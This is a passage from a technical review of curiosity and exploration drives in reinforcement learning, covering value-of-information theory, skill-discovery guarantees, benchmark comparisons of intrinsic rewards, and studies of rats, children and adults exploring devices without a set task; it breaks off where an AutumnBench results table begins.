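Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, generalise this calculation with a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process. Its state combines the physical state $s$ with the agent's whole history $h$, so learning something counts as moving to a new state. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and an optimal agent plans with its own future learning in mind. If $\bar V^*(s,h)$ is the most reward it can expect from there, and $h_0$ is its history at the outset, then

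$$\bar V^*(s,h)=\underbrace{\bar V^*(s,h)-\bar V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{\bar V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

The value of opportunity is what the physical position would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. Information that can't help the agent earn more has no value, however much of it there is. For example, an hour of television static is worth nothing. Finding that part of a maze is empty can be worth a lot, because it leaves the agent less to search.

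As defined, the value of information also includes good and bad news. An agent that discovers its device gives double the reward counts as gaining value even if the discovery changes none of its choices. But averaged over everything the agent might discover, the good and bad news cancel out, leaving only the improvement in the agent's choices.

An agent that planned this way would need no curiosity, since it would buy the probe whenever doing so was worthwhile. But Lidayan and colleagues point out that common learning algorithms plan as if their beliefs will never change. Such an agent compares "always press left" with "buy the probe, then always press left". The second plan looks worse however few points the probe takes, so the agent never buys it. A curiosity bonus of the right size corrects this mistake. A bonus of one point per bit can be the wrong size, because it would lead the agent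 to spend 0.8 points on a probe it will use once and refuse to spend 5 points on one it will use a hundred times.

This also explains why different drives suit different environments. Prediction error is a good substitute for the value of information if little happens at random and most facts are useful. Novelty works if new places tend to be worth seeing, and information gain works if nearly everything about the device matters. Each drive fails when its assumption is false. Belikov observes that some of these failures are complementary, so a combination of drives may do better than any single one.

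A bonus can also distort what the agent finally does. Lidayan and colleagues proved that, whatever the environment, the best way to learn stays the same if the bonus has the form

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1}),$$

where $\phi$ is any score for the agent's history. No other form guarantees this. Over a whole life the terms cancel, apart from a constant that the agent can't influence. For ordinary learners, which look for a good policy instead of a good way to learn, the guarantee also holds approximately, late in training, if $\phi$ never falls and has an upper limit.

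They tested this on a device with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When $\phi$ was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, and still settled on the rewarding lever. A bonus for varied behaviour, which doesn't have this form, kept it switching between the rewarding lever and useless ones indefinitely.

### Insurance against the worst reward

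These arguments all weight possible futures by their probability. An agent that can't do this might instead prepare for the worst case. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) makes a worst-case argument for skill discovery, which trains policies that an observer can tell apart.

They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. They first show that the skills alone do not include the best policy for every reward. Each skill is the best policy for some reward, but, apart from exceptional cases, the method finds no more distinct skills than there are states. A device with eight states and three actions can have up to $3^8=6{,}561$ policies that are each needed for some reward, and skill discovery would find at most eight of them.

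The average of the skills is more useful. Suppose the agent starts with a distribution over states $\rho$, an adversary chooses the reward $r$, and the agent then moves to a new distribution $\rho^*$ at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the two. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that

$$\min_{\rho}\max_{r}\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{regret}}+\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big]=\max_{p(z)}I(s;z),$$

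where $\rho^+$ is the best distribution for the reward and $z$ is the skill. The best starting point is the average of the skills that maximise the mutual information on the right. Skill discovery pushes the skills apart, and in doing so it moves their average closer to whichever policy is furthest away.

The box illustrates both results. If only the long run counts, the best set has four skills, each holding the latch and the lamp in one of their four combinations. None of these skills responds to the light, so none does well on the matching task. Their average spends equal time in all eight states. It is 2 bits from each skill but only 1.53 bits from the matching policy, so it is a better start for the matching task than for the tasks the skills solve perfectly.

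The guarantee depends heavily on how the agent adapts. The formula is equivalent to a single, exact *natural gradient* step, an update whose size is measured by how far it moves a distribution, in this case the distribution over states. To take such a step, the agent has to know how a change in its policy would change the states it visits, which is much of what it needs to learn about an unfamiliar device. The theorem doesn't account for the work of collecting data and adjusting the policy's parameters. Eysenbach and colleagues reasonably call this model of learning "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". The result gives a clear sense in which skills can be good preparation, but it doesn't show that they help a real agent learn faster.

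### Acting at random as a hedge

An agent can also guard against uncertainty about its reward by varying its actions. A *maximum-entropy* policy maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its action choices, so it varies its actions more when doing so loses little reward. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved in 2019 that such policies are optimal for certain problems in which the agent doesn't know the reward.

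One of these problems is a search without memory. Suppose the left button works with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.1, and the agent keeps pressing until something happens but can't remember what it has tried. If it always presses left, one time in ten it will press for ever. If it presses left with probability $q$, the average number of presses is

$$\frac{0.9}{q}+\frac{0.1}{1-q},$$

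which is smallest at $q=0.75$, where it is 1.6. In general the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the agent's beliefs, and a maximum-entropy policy with a suitable reward produces exactly these.

They later proved a worst-case version. For a single choice between actions with expected rewards $r(a)$, the entropy objective equals the least the agent can earn if an adversary may substitute any rewards $\tilde r$ that satisfy

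$$\sum_a e^{\,r(a)-\tilde r(a)}\le 1.$$

If two buttons both have $r=0$, the adversary can push one button's reward down towards zero only by making the other's very large. An agent that always presses the same button may earn almost nothing, while one that chooses by coin flip is guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.69. Choosing at random therefore makes the agent robust to uncertain rewards, but against a rather unusual adversary, which must raise one button's reward whenever it lowers the other's.

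Neither result gives the agent a reason to learn. In the search problem, an agent that could remember one failed press would try the other button next, and would need 1.1 presses on average instead of 1.6. Randomness here makes up for a lack of knowledge that curiosity could help the agent gain.

### Information for its own sake

Other accounts treat curiosity as an end in itself rather than justifying it by later rewards. Laurent Orseau proposed *knowledge-seeking agents* in 2011. Such an agent has a list of hypotheses about its environment, with a probability for each, and its only goal is to learn which is true. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter developed a version for environments with random events, in which the agent's reward is its total information gain about the hypotheses over its whole future.

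This agent values the probe at one bit whether it will use the device a hundred times or never. Its hypotheses are about rules, such as how often the light changes, so it doesn't get stuck on noise. Orseau and colleagues proved that it eventually learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps where it could learn nothing more. In the most general version, its list of hypotheses contains every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. No real machine could run that version, so it is an ideal to approximate.

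The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues start from survival. A living thing has to keep its body within narrow limits, so it must avoid observations that would be surprising for a creature of its kind. From this they arrive at *expected free energy*, which the agent tries to make as small as possible:

$$G(a)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\tilde P(o)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s\mid a)\big)\right].$$

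Here $o$ is what the agent will observe after action $a$, $\tilde P$ is high for the observations the agent prefers, and $Q$ is its belief about the hidden state $s$. The left-hand term favours actions that lead to preferred observations, and the right-hand term favours actions that are informative about the hidden state. An agent that has no preference among observations chooses actions only for the information they give about the hidden state.

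The claim that curiosity follows from the need to survive is disputed. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued in 2020 that the natural way to extend free energy to future observations gives a quantity that discourages exploration. Expected free energy differs from that quantity by an information-gain term. If they are right, the theory assumes that information is valuable in itself, just as Orseau's does. Because this term measures information about the hidden state instead of a rule, an agent without preferences would keep lifting a flap that covered the box's light.

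### Is curiosity a form of reward-robustness?

For the accounts based on usefulness and insurance, the answer is mostly yes, because they treat curiosity as at best a means to reward-robustness. The value of information is an average over what the agent may face, so when the agent is also uncertain about the reward, it becomes the average form of reward-robustness. Dubey and Griffiths's $p_k$ is a simple reward prior over items, and Eysenbach's theorem is a worst-case guarantee that includes a penalty for adapting.

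Being curious is still different from being ready for many rewards. Singh's agents have one fixed measure of success but are uncertain about their surroundings, so curiosity can help them even though their purpose is never in doubt. An agent with an accurate manual could be ready for many rewards without any curiosity, while a curious agent might stare at static and learn nothing that prepares it for any reward. A drive is worth including only if it makes a particular kind of learner do better in a particular range of environments.

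Valuing information for itself gives an agent a standard it can apply before anyone has said what the device is for. The usefulness accounts all require some estimate of later tasks, which an agent with an unfamiliar device may lack. The standards can agree when the agent has no reason to think one question more important than another. For example, if it faces many two-button puzzles like the one above, all equally likely to come up later, every bit is worth the same number of points, so an agent that collects the most bits also collects the most value.

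The information a probe yields no longer matches its usefulness once the questions differ. If the agent is already 90% sure which button works, a probe still yields 0.47 bits, but it improves only one guess in ten. Each bit is then worth 0.21 points per later use, compared with 0.5 when the agent had no idea. An information seeker therefore spends too much effort confirming what it nearly knows. It also never decides that it knows enough, while an agent that cares about usefulness stops once the next fact would take more effort to learn than it could be worth.

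### Reasons to explore and reasons to leave things out

Most of these arguments justify exploring but assume the abstraction is already given. Singh and colleagues gave their agents a ready-made list of state features and chose by hand which of these the reward could depend on. Dubey and Griffiths start from a list of separate items, so their agent never has to decide what counts as an item, or notice that the latch and the lamp belong together. Eysenbach's guarantee requires the full state. If the agent had dropped the light from its model because none of its four skills used it, adaptation could not produce the matching policy.

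The accounts that value information for itself do favour some models over others. Orseau's general agent gives more weight to shorter programs, and Friston's theory penalises complicated beliefs when the agent fits its model to what it has seen. But like minimum description length, both require the model to account for every observation, so the model still has to include the light.

The value of information can also measure how useful a single detail is. Under the prior with 90% lamp tasks and 10% matching tasks, an agent whose model includes the light earns an average of 0.04 more points per step. If adding the light takes effort or memory equivalent to one point, the agent should include it only if it expects to use the box for more than 25 steps. This rule for abstraction is usable and needs no separate limit on memory, but the 0.04 comes entirely from the reward prior.

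The optimal reward problem could supply such a rule too, although Singh and colleagues don't use it that way. Their formula searches over rewards, but it could also search over abstractions, scoring each by how well learners that used it did across many environments. Evolution has in effect run this search on the senses, and an animal that can't detect something never has to learn to ignore it. An agent that inherited its abstraction this way could leave out the light the first time it encountered the box, but only because similar lights had rarely mattered to its predecessors.

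## Which drives have built the most useful models in experiments?

A theory can explain why a limited learner should be curious without settling which drive it should have. To compare drives, researchers let an agent explore without a task, then give it tasks and measure how much the exploration helped. For a long time, most tested only a few drives, each with its own learning system, so it was hard to tell whether good results came from the drive or the learning system.

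### Curiosity about objects

In *COBRA*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a simulated touch screen showing a few coloured shapes. The agent moves a shape by clicking on it and then clicking in a direction. Each shape covers about 1.7% of the screen, so random clicks rarely move anything and give a model too few examples of movement to learn from.

One network learned, without labels, to split the picture into separate objects. A second learned to predict what a click does to each object, and a third chose clicks whose effects the second was likely to get wrong. Clicks on empty space change nothing, so their effects soon become predictable, and the agent learned to click on the shapes.

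The researchers then froze all three networks and set tasks such as sorting the shapes by colour. For each task the agent only had to learn which arrangements earned a reward, and this usually took 100 to 1,000 rewarded steps. A standard learner without a model needed between a million and a hundred million steps, even when it used COBRA's vision and its way of choosing clicks. But nothing on this screen moves by itself, and the shapes never collide. Watters and colleagues note that prediction error would not suit an environment with unpredictable dynamics.

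In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022) moved on to objects that collide, and replaced prediction error with disagreement between models as the drive. A simulated robot arm played with four blocks for 600,000 steps, or about six and a half hours of robot time. It planned 30 steps ahead, looking for actions whose outcomes its five models disagreed about most. The researchers then wrote a reward for each task, and the arm used the same models to plan for it without further training.

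The models have a notion of objects built in. If $s_i$ is the state of block $i$, and $c$ is the state of the arm together with its action, each model predicts

$$\hat s_i'=s_i+g_{\text{node}}\Big(s_i,\;c,\;\underset{j\neq i}{\text{mean}}\;g_{\text{edge}}(s_i,s_j,c)\Big).$$

The function $g_{\text{edge}}$ describes how one block affects another, and $g_{\text{node}}$ describes how a block moves as a result. Both functions are the same for every block, so one step of play with four blocks gives four examples of how a block moves and twelve of how one block affects another. An ordinary network has to learn about each block separately. The table shows the share of blocks that ended up in the right place, except for stacking, where only a complete tower counted.

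| Task with four blocks | Objects built in | Ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put each block in its place | 97% | 83% |
| Turn each block by 90 degrees | 88% | 25% |
| Throw each block onto a target out of reach | 61% | 32% |
| Stack all four | 2% | 0% |

The arm could stack two blocks 91% of the time and three blocks 27% of the time.

Building objects into the models also changed where the agent explored. In a simpler world, where the agent pushed objects around a floor, the structured models' predictions soon differed mainly near the objects, so the agent went there. The ordinary networks took more than four times as long to reach that point. After 100 rounds of play, the agent with structured models could bring 70% of the objects to a target, compared with 8% for the agent with ordinary networks. After 250 rounds both managed about 90%, so in that world the built-in objects only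 sped up learning. They helped more with the robot arm, where the ordinary network was still behind on placing and turning blocks after 100 extra rounds. The structured models could also handle six blocks after playing with only four.

The researchers had partly decided which details to include, though. The arm received a list of blocks with their positions, orientations and velocities, so it never had to work out that each block was a separate object. COBRA did find objects in images, but in a much simpler environment.

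### Twenty-four drives in one agent

Keller and colleagues made a broader comparison possible by putting nine curiosity drives, four entropy drives and eleven competency drives into the same agent. Each test went as follows:

1. The agent explores for a million steps, or five million in a crafting game. Its exploration policy practises inside the world model, on the intrinsic reward alone.
2. A separate network learns to predict the task's reward, and a separate task policy practises inside the model on those predictions. Neither can change the world model or the exploration policy.
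3. The researchers test the task policy immediately, which measures zero-shot control. To measure adaptation, they instead keep the model and the recorded experience, start a new task policy, and let it practise in the real environment.

The task's reward therefore exists during exploration, but it affects neither the experience the agent collects nor what the model keeps.

Many drives led to scores as high as those of agents trained on the task when the agent had a simulated body and could sense its joints directly. These scores are averages over 25 tasks that leave out the best and worst quarter, so a drive could fail at a few tasks and still match the trained agents. The crafting game Craftax was much harder. With images of the game as input, the best drive reached 51% of the trained agent's score, and many of the entropy and competency drives that had beaten random exploration with the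 simulated bodies gave no benefit.

Images alone don't explain the drop. Even when the agent saw a walking body only through a camera, exploration prepared it to walk and run about as well as training on those tasks did. Keller and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the game's structure, because an agent has to find materials and combine them in the right order to make items such as a stone pickaxe.

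Exploration helped more once the agent could practise. After 500,000 steps of practice at the crafting game, the best explorer scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

That comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, the explorer took 5.5 million steps to get where the other agent got in 3.1 million, so skipping exploration would have been quicker for a single task. Exploration saved about 2.6 million steps on the task itself, and if a second task benefited equally, the combined savings would exceed the steps spent exploring.

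The best score came from a drive called Never Give Up, which multiplies two measures of novelty: how much a state differs from others in the same episode, and how unfamiliar it is over the agent's whole life. Keller and colleagues suggest that the episode-level measure acts as an extra memory, which helps in a game where each step builds on earlier ones. This explanation is plausible but not yet convincing, because making a pickaxe takes much longer than the imagined 15-step sequences on which the exploration policy practised, and during practice the measure could only compare states within the same sequence.

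The curiosity family ranked highest overall. The researchers ranked the drives in six settings, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and averaged the scores of the four strongest drives in each family. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entropy family, which had only four drives, so even its weakest counted. The competency family came last even though its seven weakest drives were left out.

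### Why control-based drives did poorly from images

An agent with a competency drive must estimate how much information its choices carry about what happens next. Keller and colleagues suspect that these estimates become unreliable when the observations are images, but they did not test this separately.

An image also contains many differences that don't matter, which gives an agent even more opportunities for the tiny, useless movements that some empowerment agents learned. This would fit another result from the crafting game, where curiosity and entropy drives did best with a model that rebuilds the whole image, while competency drives did better with the two methods that don't rebuild it and are freer to leave out visual detail.

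The experiment also put these drives at a disadvantage. Most of them teach the agent a set of skills, but neither the world model nor the later task policies used these skills, so the drives were judged only on the experience they had collected. Two of the empowerment drives left out the search for the most informative actions, which is part of the definition of empowerment. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that planning with the skills might help on long tasks. The results are good evidence that current competency drives collect less useful experience from images, but weaker evidence against using control to decide what a model should contain.

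### Simple and elaborate curiosity

Many drives are refinements of simpler ones, and using the same agent for all of them lets us check whether the refinements help. The table shows how much exploration raised the score after practice, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score, averaged over nine combinations of task and representation method.

| Simpler drive | Gain | More elaborate relative | Gain |
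| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 17.7 | Prediction error, in features that help identify the action | 12.8 |
| Disagreement | 19.8 | Disagreement, minus what earlier planned steps would explain | 10.7 |
| Lifelong novelty | 20.1 | Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| Distance to remembered states | −1.7 | Distance to remembered states, in features that sort states into types | 25.8 |

The two refinements of curiosity in the upper rows made the results worse, probably in part because the world model already filters out irrelevant detail. An agent that compares raw images needs some way to ignore pixels that don't matter, but every drive in this experiment worked from the model's internal state, which is a compressed summary of what the agent has seen. Learning another set of features on top of it adds little. The simulation also had nothing like a noisy television for the agent to get stuck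 on, so protection against noise was of little use.

The refinements in the lower rows helped, and the largest gain in the table came from an entropy drive called Proto-RL. The simpler drive it is paired with may be an unusually weak starting point, because the researchers trained its features to make states look more novel, which its inventors did not do. Keller and colleagues warn that the drives in each pair differ in more than complexity. The table supports trying the simpler drive first, but it doesn't show that complexity itself is harmful.

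### Too much practice inside the model

If a model is good, training a task policy inside it for longer should improve the policy's performance. To test this, the researchers trained task policies inside the finished model for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates before using them in the real environment. With the walking body seen through a camera, more training led to better scores, both immediately and after adaptation.

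In the crafting game, practice inside the model improved the immediate score up to 50,000 updates and then stopped helping. It made adaptation worse throughout, and much worse at 500,000 updates. Keller and colleagues explain that the model may be accurate about familiar situations but poor on the steps needed to get further. A policy that practises in such a model for a long time becomes very good at the familiar part and increasingly sticks to it.

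The same thing could happen with the box. Suppose an agent has hardly ever seen the latch open, and its model wrongly predicts that button A never does anything. After a little practice inside the model, the agent still presses A now and then, so it would soon discover in the real world that A can light the lamp. After a great deal of practice, it stops pressing A and no longer collects the evidence that would correct the model.

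### Planning with models learned from recordings

Another group of experiments leaves out the drive and starts from recordings that contain actions and observations but no rewards.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 23 sets of recordings from simple navigation tasks. Five learned policies directly. The sixth learned a model and planned with it, by searching for actions that would bring the predicted state close to the goal. With plentiful, good recordings, planning did worst, reaching 80% of its goals while the others reached between 86% and 100%. It did best when conditions changed. After training on random movement in only five mazes, it was the only method that reliably found its way through new ones. It could also switch from reaching a target to fleeing from it without retraining, once the researchers reversed the sign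 of the planner's objective. However, planning took about 100 times as long as the other methods.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, simplified this kind of model. An encoder turns each image into a short code $z$, and a predictor estimates the next code from the current one and the action. Training minimises

$$\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z).$$

If the encoder were trained only to reduce prediction error, it could give every image the same code, and the predictions would always be right. The added term prevents this by spreading the codes out in a bell-shaped distribution. On PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into position, the model's success rate was 18% higher than that of the model Sobal's team had used.

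Neither term specifies what the codes should record. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on a scene with several small objects. It succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials, compared with 98% on PushT. The codes contained neither the objects' positions nor the position of the pusher the agent controlled. Random actions changed only 0.37% of the image per step, compared with 0.64% on PushT, so an encoder that ignored everything movable still had a low prediction error.

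To fix this, they trained another network to infer the action from two consecutive codes and used its errors to adjust the encoder. Success rose to 35%, although most of that came from moving the pusher to a target. On the hard pushing tasks, it rose from 0 to 16%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the actions so that the network learned from wrong answers. (Sobal's team had included a similar term, which Maes's simpler formula leaves out.) The recordings and planner were the same with and without the fix, so the change in training loss determined whether the model contained the one thing the agent could control.

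A better loss can't make up for evidence missing from a recording. If the person operating the box always pressed A when the latch was open and the lamp was off, the recording contains nothing about what B does in that state, so a model can't learn it from the recording. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) proves that the effect of an action stays undetermined wherever the recorded behaviour never varied. Its solution is to run different actions from the same state and train on the comparison. These extra trials amount to only about 0.5% of the recorded data.

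Exploration can provide variety, but the drive that does best in simulation may not suit a real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a robot that learns a video model from its own play. Its designers decided against rewarding the robot for exploring whatever its model was uncertain about. The model would have needed constant updates, and the reward would have drifted as the model changed, making the robot harder to monitor and keep safe. They aimed for varied behaviour instead.

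### What the scores leave out

Keller and colleagues compared drives by the experience they collect, so their ranking is weak evidence of which details a drive would select. On the box, even random pressing soon produces a complete record, so all 24 drives would probably lead to nearly the same model. Differences between drives appear in environments where useful experience is hard to find.

The scores also don't penalize needless detail. The agent in the crafting game had a large model, of a type with about 200 million parameters, and lost nothing by keeping a meaningless light in the model as long as there was room. The comparison of three representation methods comes closer to testing which details to keep, but the methods also differ in their networks and loss weights. Keller and colleagues present it as a comparison of whole strategies.

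People also chose the later tasks. Standing, walking, crafting and stacking all reward an agent for making something happen, and none of them tests whether the agent would notice that an uncontrollable light had started to behave differently. Sancaktar and colleagues adjusted their rewards to get the behaviour they wanted. When the task was to turn blocks over, they added a small bonus for keeping the arm near its starting position, because this helped the arm turn the blocks in place instead of flicking them from the side.

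Averaging scores over a chosen set of tasks acts like a prior over rewards, so a different set can change which drive ranks first. Keller and colleagues also tested the drives in a simulated kitchen, where the agents explored for a million steps. Afterward, one agent with a novelty drive opened the microwave every time, but none could open the hinged cabinet. If the only task had been to operate the bottom burner, Proto-RL would have ranked first with a success rate of 20%, and the other 23 drives would have tied at zero.

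## How do people explore a device when no task is set?

Designers specified all 24 drives in Keller's comparison, and the training loss determined what the agents' models kept. Rats, children and adults explore without being given a formula. Their first attempts and their mistakes are evidence of how a learner can choose which details to keep without a reward.

### Rats in a maze

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions, once a day, and counted their wrong turns. One group always found food at the end, and another never did. A third group found food only from day 11 on.

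Until then, the third group went into blind alleys about as often as the rats that never found food. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without a reward but didn't use it until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

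The result was awkward for Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which says that animals learn by repeating whatever has led to a reward. Defenders of the law replied that the unfed rats also improved a little over the ten days, so something must have been rewarding them, most obviously getting out of the maze. But a faint reward for leaving the maze doesn't easily explain why rats fed once did as well as rats fed eleven times. Followers of the psychologist Clark Hull came to accept that food affects how hard a rat tries more than what it learns, which concedes most of Tolman's point. Later experiments had mixed results.

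Jin and colleagues later formalised the rats' situation, in which an agent explores first and learns its reward afterwards. We learn less about abstraction from the rats, because Tolman and Honzik measured only wrong turns. The rats clearly remembered the layout, but we can't tell whether they also remembered the smell of each corridor.

### Seven students and a toy tank

Jeff Shrager and David Klahr asked seven undergraduates, working separately, to "figure out" a toy called BigTrak and to describe their thinking as they explored it. BigTrak is a battery-powered tank with a keypad on its back (Shrager, 1987, *Theory Change via View Application in Instructionless Learning*). The students had no manual or advice, and could do anything to the toy that wouldn't break it. Shrager calls this *instructionless learning*.

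BigTrak is harder to model than the box because part of its state is hidden. The direction keys and numbers add steps to a memory, and GO runs them. If a student doesn't press CLR first, the new steps go after the old ones, so the tank's behaviour can depend on keys the student pressed minutes earlier. A number's unit also depends on the key before it. After a turn key, numbers work like the minutes on a clock face, so 15 is a right angle, and after HOLD they are tenths of a second.

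Within 30 to 45 minutes, each student had a theory that was correct in most respects. The students took 33 to 68 trials, with an average of 52, while Keller's agents explored for at least a million steps. The agents began with no knowledge, so the comparison is unfair, but it gives an idea of how much the students' earlier knowledge helped them.

The students sometimes pressed an unfamiliar key just to see what would happen, and sometimes tested a definite prediction. They also wrote "exercises", programs that combined several keys they thought they understood. These programs generally got longer during the session.

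They often changed their theories when the tank did something unexpected, or when they moved on to a new key. When a prediction failed, they usually changed the theory to fit what the tank had done, without working out why the prediction was wrong.

A single idea could change many beliefs at once. Suppose a student starts with the theory that pressing CLR, forward, 9 and GO makes the tank move forward nine units. If the student then realizes that the toy is *programmable*, nearly every key gets a new meaning. The arrow and number keys store a step in memory, GO runs the stored steps, and CLR erases them. The students already knew about programs, memories and clock faces, and they tried those ideas on the toy rather than building them up from the tank's movements.

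Shrager wrote a program called IE that learns BigTrak in this way. It has eight ready-made ideas, called *views*, such as clearing a memory or giving a command with a number attached. When a prediction fails and the program can't find the cause, it merges one of these views into its theory. IE shows that the explanation can work, but it is weak evidence that people learn this way, because Shrager took the views from his records of the students and sometimes did the program's fault-finding by hand.

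The students' idea of when they were finished is the most relevant part for abstraction, because it gave them a standard for how much detail to include that didn't depend on a reward. They seemed to interpret "figure out" as a request to find a role for every physical part of the toy. Shrager gave IE the same aim, and it stops when every part has a role and it can correctly predict the results of exercises that use everything it has learned.

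Some students also got stuck here. Apart from the keys, most of BigTrak's visible features are decoration, and these students were still confused about them at the end. On the box, a person who wanted to explain every visible feature would keep trying to find out what the indicator light is for, even if it has no purpose. Shrager accepts that a complete theory would have to explain how people decide which features are relevant, but leaves that question open.

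### How a hypothesis determines what to record

In 1988, David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar used BigTrak for a narrower puzzle. They taught people the basic keys, then asked them to discover what another key, RPT, did. Entering a number $N$ after RPT makes the tank repeat the last $N$ steps of the program once. Most people first guessed that $N$ was how many times the tank would repeat either the whole program or its last step.

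A poor experiment can't separate these rules. If the program has one step and $N$ is 1, all three rules predict a single repeat. With three steps and $N=2$, they differ:

| Rule | What the tank does after the three steps |
| --- | --- |
| Repeat the whole program $N$ times | Steps 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 |
| Repeat the last step $N$ times | Steps 3, 3 |
| Repeat the last $N$ steps once (correct) | Steps 2, 3 |

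A much longer program would separate them too, but it would be hard to follow what the tank was doing.

Klahr and Dunbar called participants "theorists" if they mainly searched for possible rules and used experiments to check them, and "experimenters" if they kept running programs until the results suggested a rule. In another study, people had to propose rules before they could experiment with the key. Klahr reports that those who couldn't think of the correct rule at that stage discovered it only by generalising from their later results. He and Dunbar concluded that discovery involves searching a space of hypotheses and a space of experiments, and that each search influences the other.

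The choice of experiment determines what the learner observes, and the hypothesis affects which details the learner keeps. Someone who believes that $N$ is a number of repeats may only count the tank's extra movements. In the table, the second and third rules both predict two extra steps, so a person couldn't tell them apart without recording which steps the tank repeated. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added spaces of data representations and experimental paradigms to the original two, which makes the choice of abstraction part of the search. The learner still needs some reason to prefer one representation over another, and in the RPT studies the researchers supplied that reason by asking about one particular key.

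### Children with ambiguous toys

Preschool children at play come closer to having no task. Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz (2011) showed them a machine that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. Some children saw four beads that all worked, while others saw four beads of which only two worked. Each child then played with the machine and two more beads that were joined together.

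The joined beads set off the machine as a pair. About half of the children who had seen mixed results pulled the pair apart and tried each bead separately, but almost none of the others did. When the beads were impossible to separate, some children turned the pair so that only one bead touched the machine, although nobody had shown them how.

An agent that seeks information gain would do the same. If all beads are known to work, testing them separately provides no information. If each bead has an even chance of working, a pair that sets off the machine has three equally likely explanations: the left bead works, the right bead works, or both do. Trying each bead separately then gives $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The result doesn't show that children value information for its own sake, because knowing which bead works is also useful for making music later.

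Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) studied how teaching changes play, using a toy with several functions that weren't obvious, including a tube that squeaked when someone pulled it. Some children watched an adult who seemed to know the toy demonstrate the squeak on purpose, while others watched an adult who seemed to discover it by accident. The children who had been taught spent less time playing with the toy and discovered fewer of its other functions.

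This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a child thinks there is an even chance that the toy does something else, and that a helpful expert would demonstrate the other function four times out of five. If the expert shows only the squeak, the chance that there is another function falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1}=\frac16.$$

An accidental squeak gives the child no reason to change the original estimate of what the toy can do, so there is still more to gain from exploring. The taught children wrongly assumed that the person showing them the squeak was demonstrating everything the toy could do. They therefore explored less, and any model they formed would have left out the other functions.

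### Curiosity and control in games

Games let researchers study many more choices. Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) analysed records from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements, including water and fire, and combine them to create up to 720 objects, without being told which combinations will work.

The players tended to create objects that would let them create more objects, which is a form of empowerment. This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, so people were using what they knew about the world rather than calculating empowerment from the game's rules, which they didn't yet know. For example, someone can guess that a tool will combine with more things than smoke will, before trying either.

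Yuqing Du and colleagues (2023) compared adults, children and AI agents in the survival game Crafter. For people, both the variety of states they visited and their empowerment, or control over the environment, consistently correlated with progress in exploring the game. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. These correlations don't show that people were pursuing control, because making a pickaxe, for example, gives a player more options whatever the reason for making it.

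Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, examined how the two drives might work together. They simulated agents exploring a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. They tested no human players, so their results can only suggest an explanation of what people do.

With a ready-made list of states, an agent that sought information gain discovered the most. But it kept returning to the ice to learn where it would slide, and often slid into the lava. An agent that sought only empowerment stayed where it started, because unexplored places seemed to offer no control. In a state it had never visited, its model gave every action the same outcome probabilities.

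An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there. It discovered more new states per death than an agent given only one of the rewards. The benefit was smaller when the agents had to learn their own representation of states from images, using DreamerV3.

The combination is a plausible explanation for the Crafter results, but it doesn't explain the behavior of the *Little Alchemy 2* players, because they could guess what would give them control before they tried it.

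### People and AI systems on AutumnBench

AutumnBench, which Warrier and colleagues built for their WorldTest protocol, tests people and AI systems in the same 43 small, unfamiliar grid worlds. Most are 16 by 16 cells, and none has more than five types of object. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate things like plant growth. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance.

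While exploring, the player can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait or reset, with no reward or time limit. One of three tests follows:

- *Prediction:* the player watches a partly hidden recording and picks the missing part of the final frame from six options.
- *Change detection:* the player has to identify when a rule changed. A late answer gets partial credit, while an answer before the change gets nothing.
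- *Planning:* the player has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement without resetting.

The researchers recruited 517 people and gave each problem to 20 of them. The human score was 90.2%. The models did much worse, both in the original tests and when the researchers added Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026:

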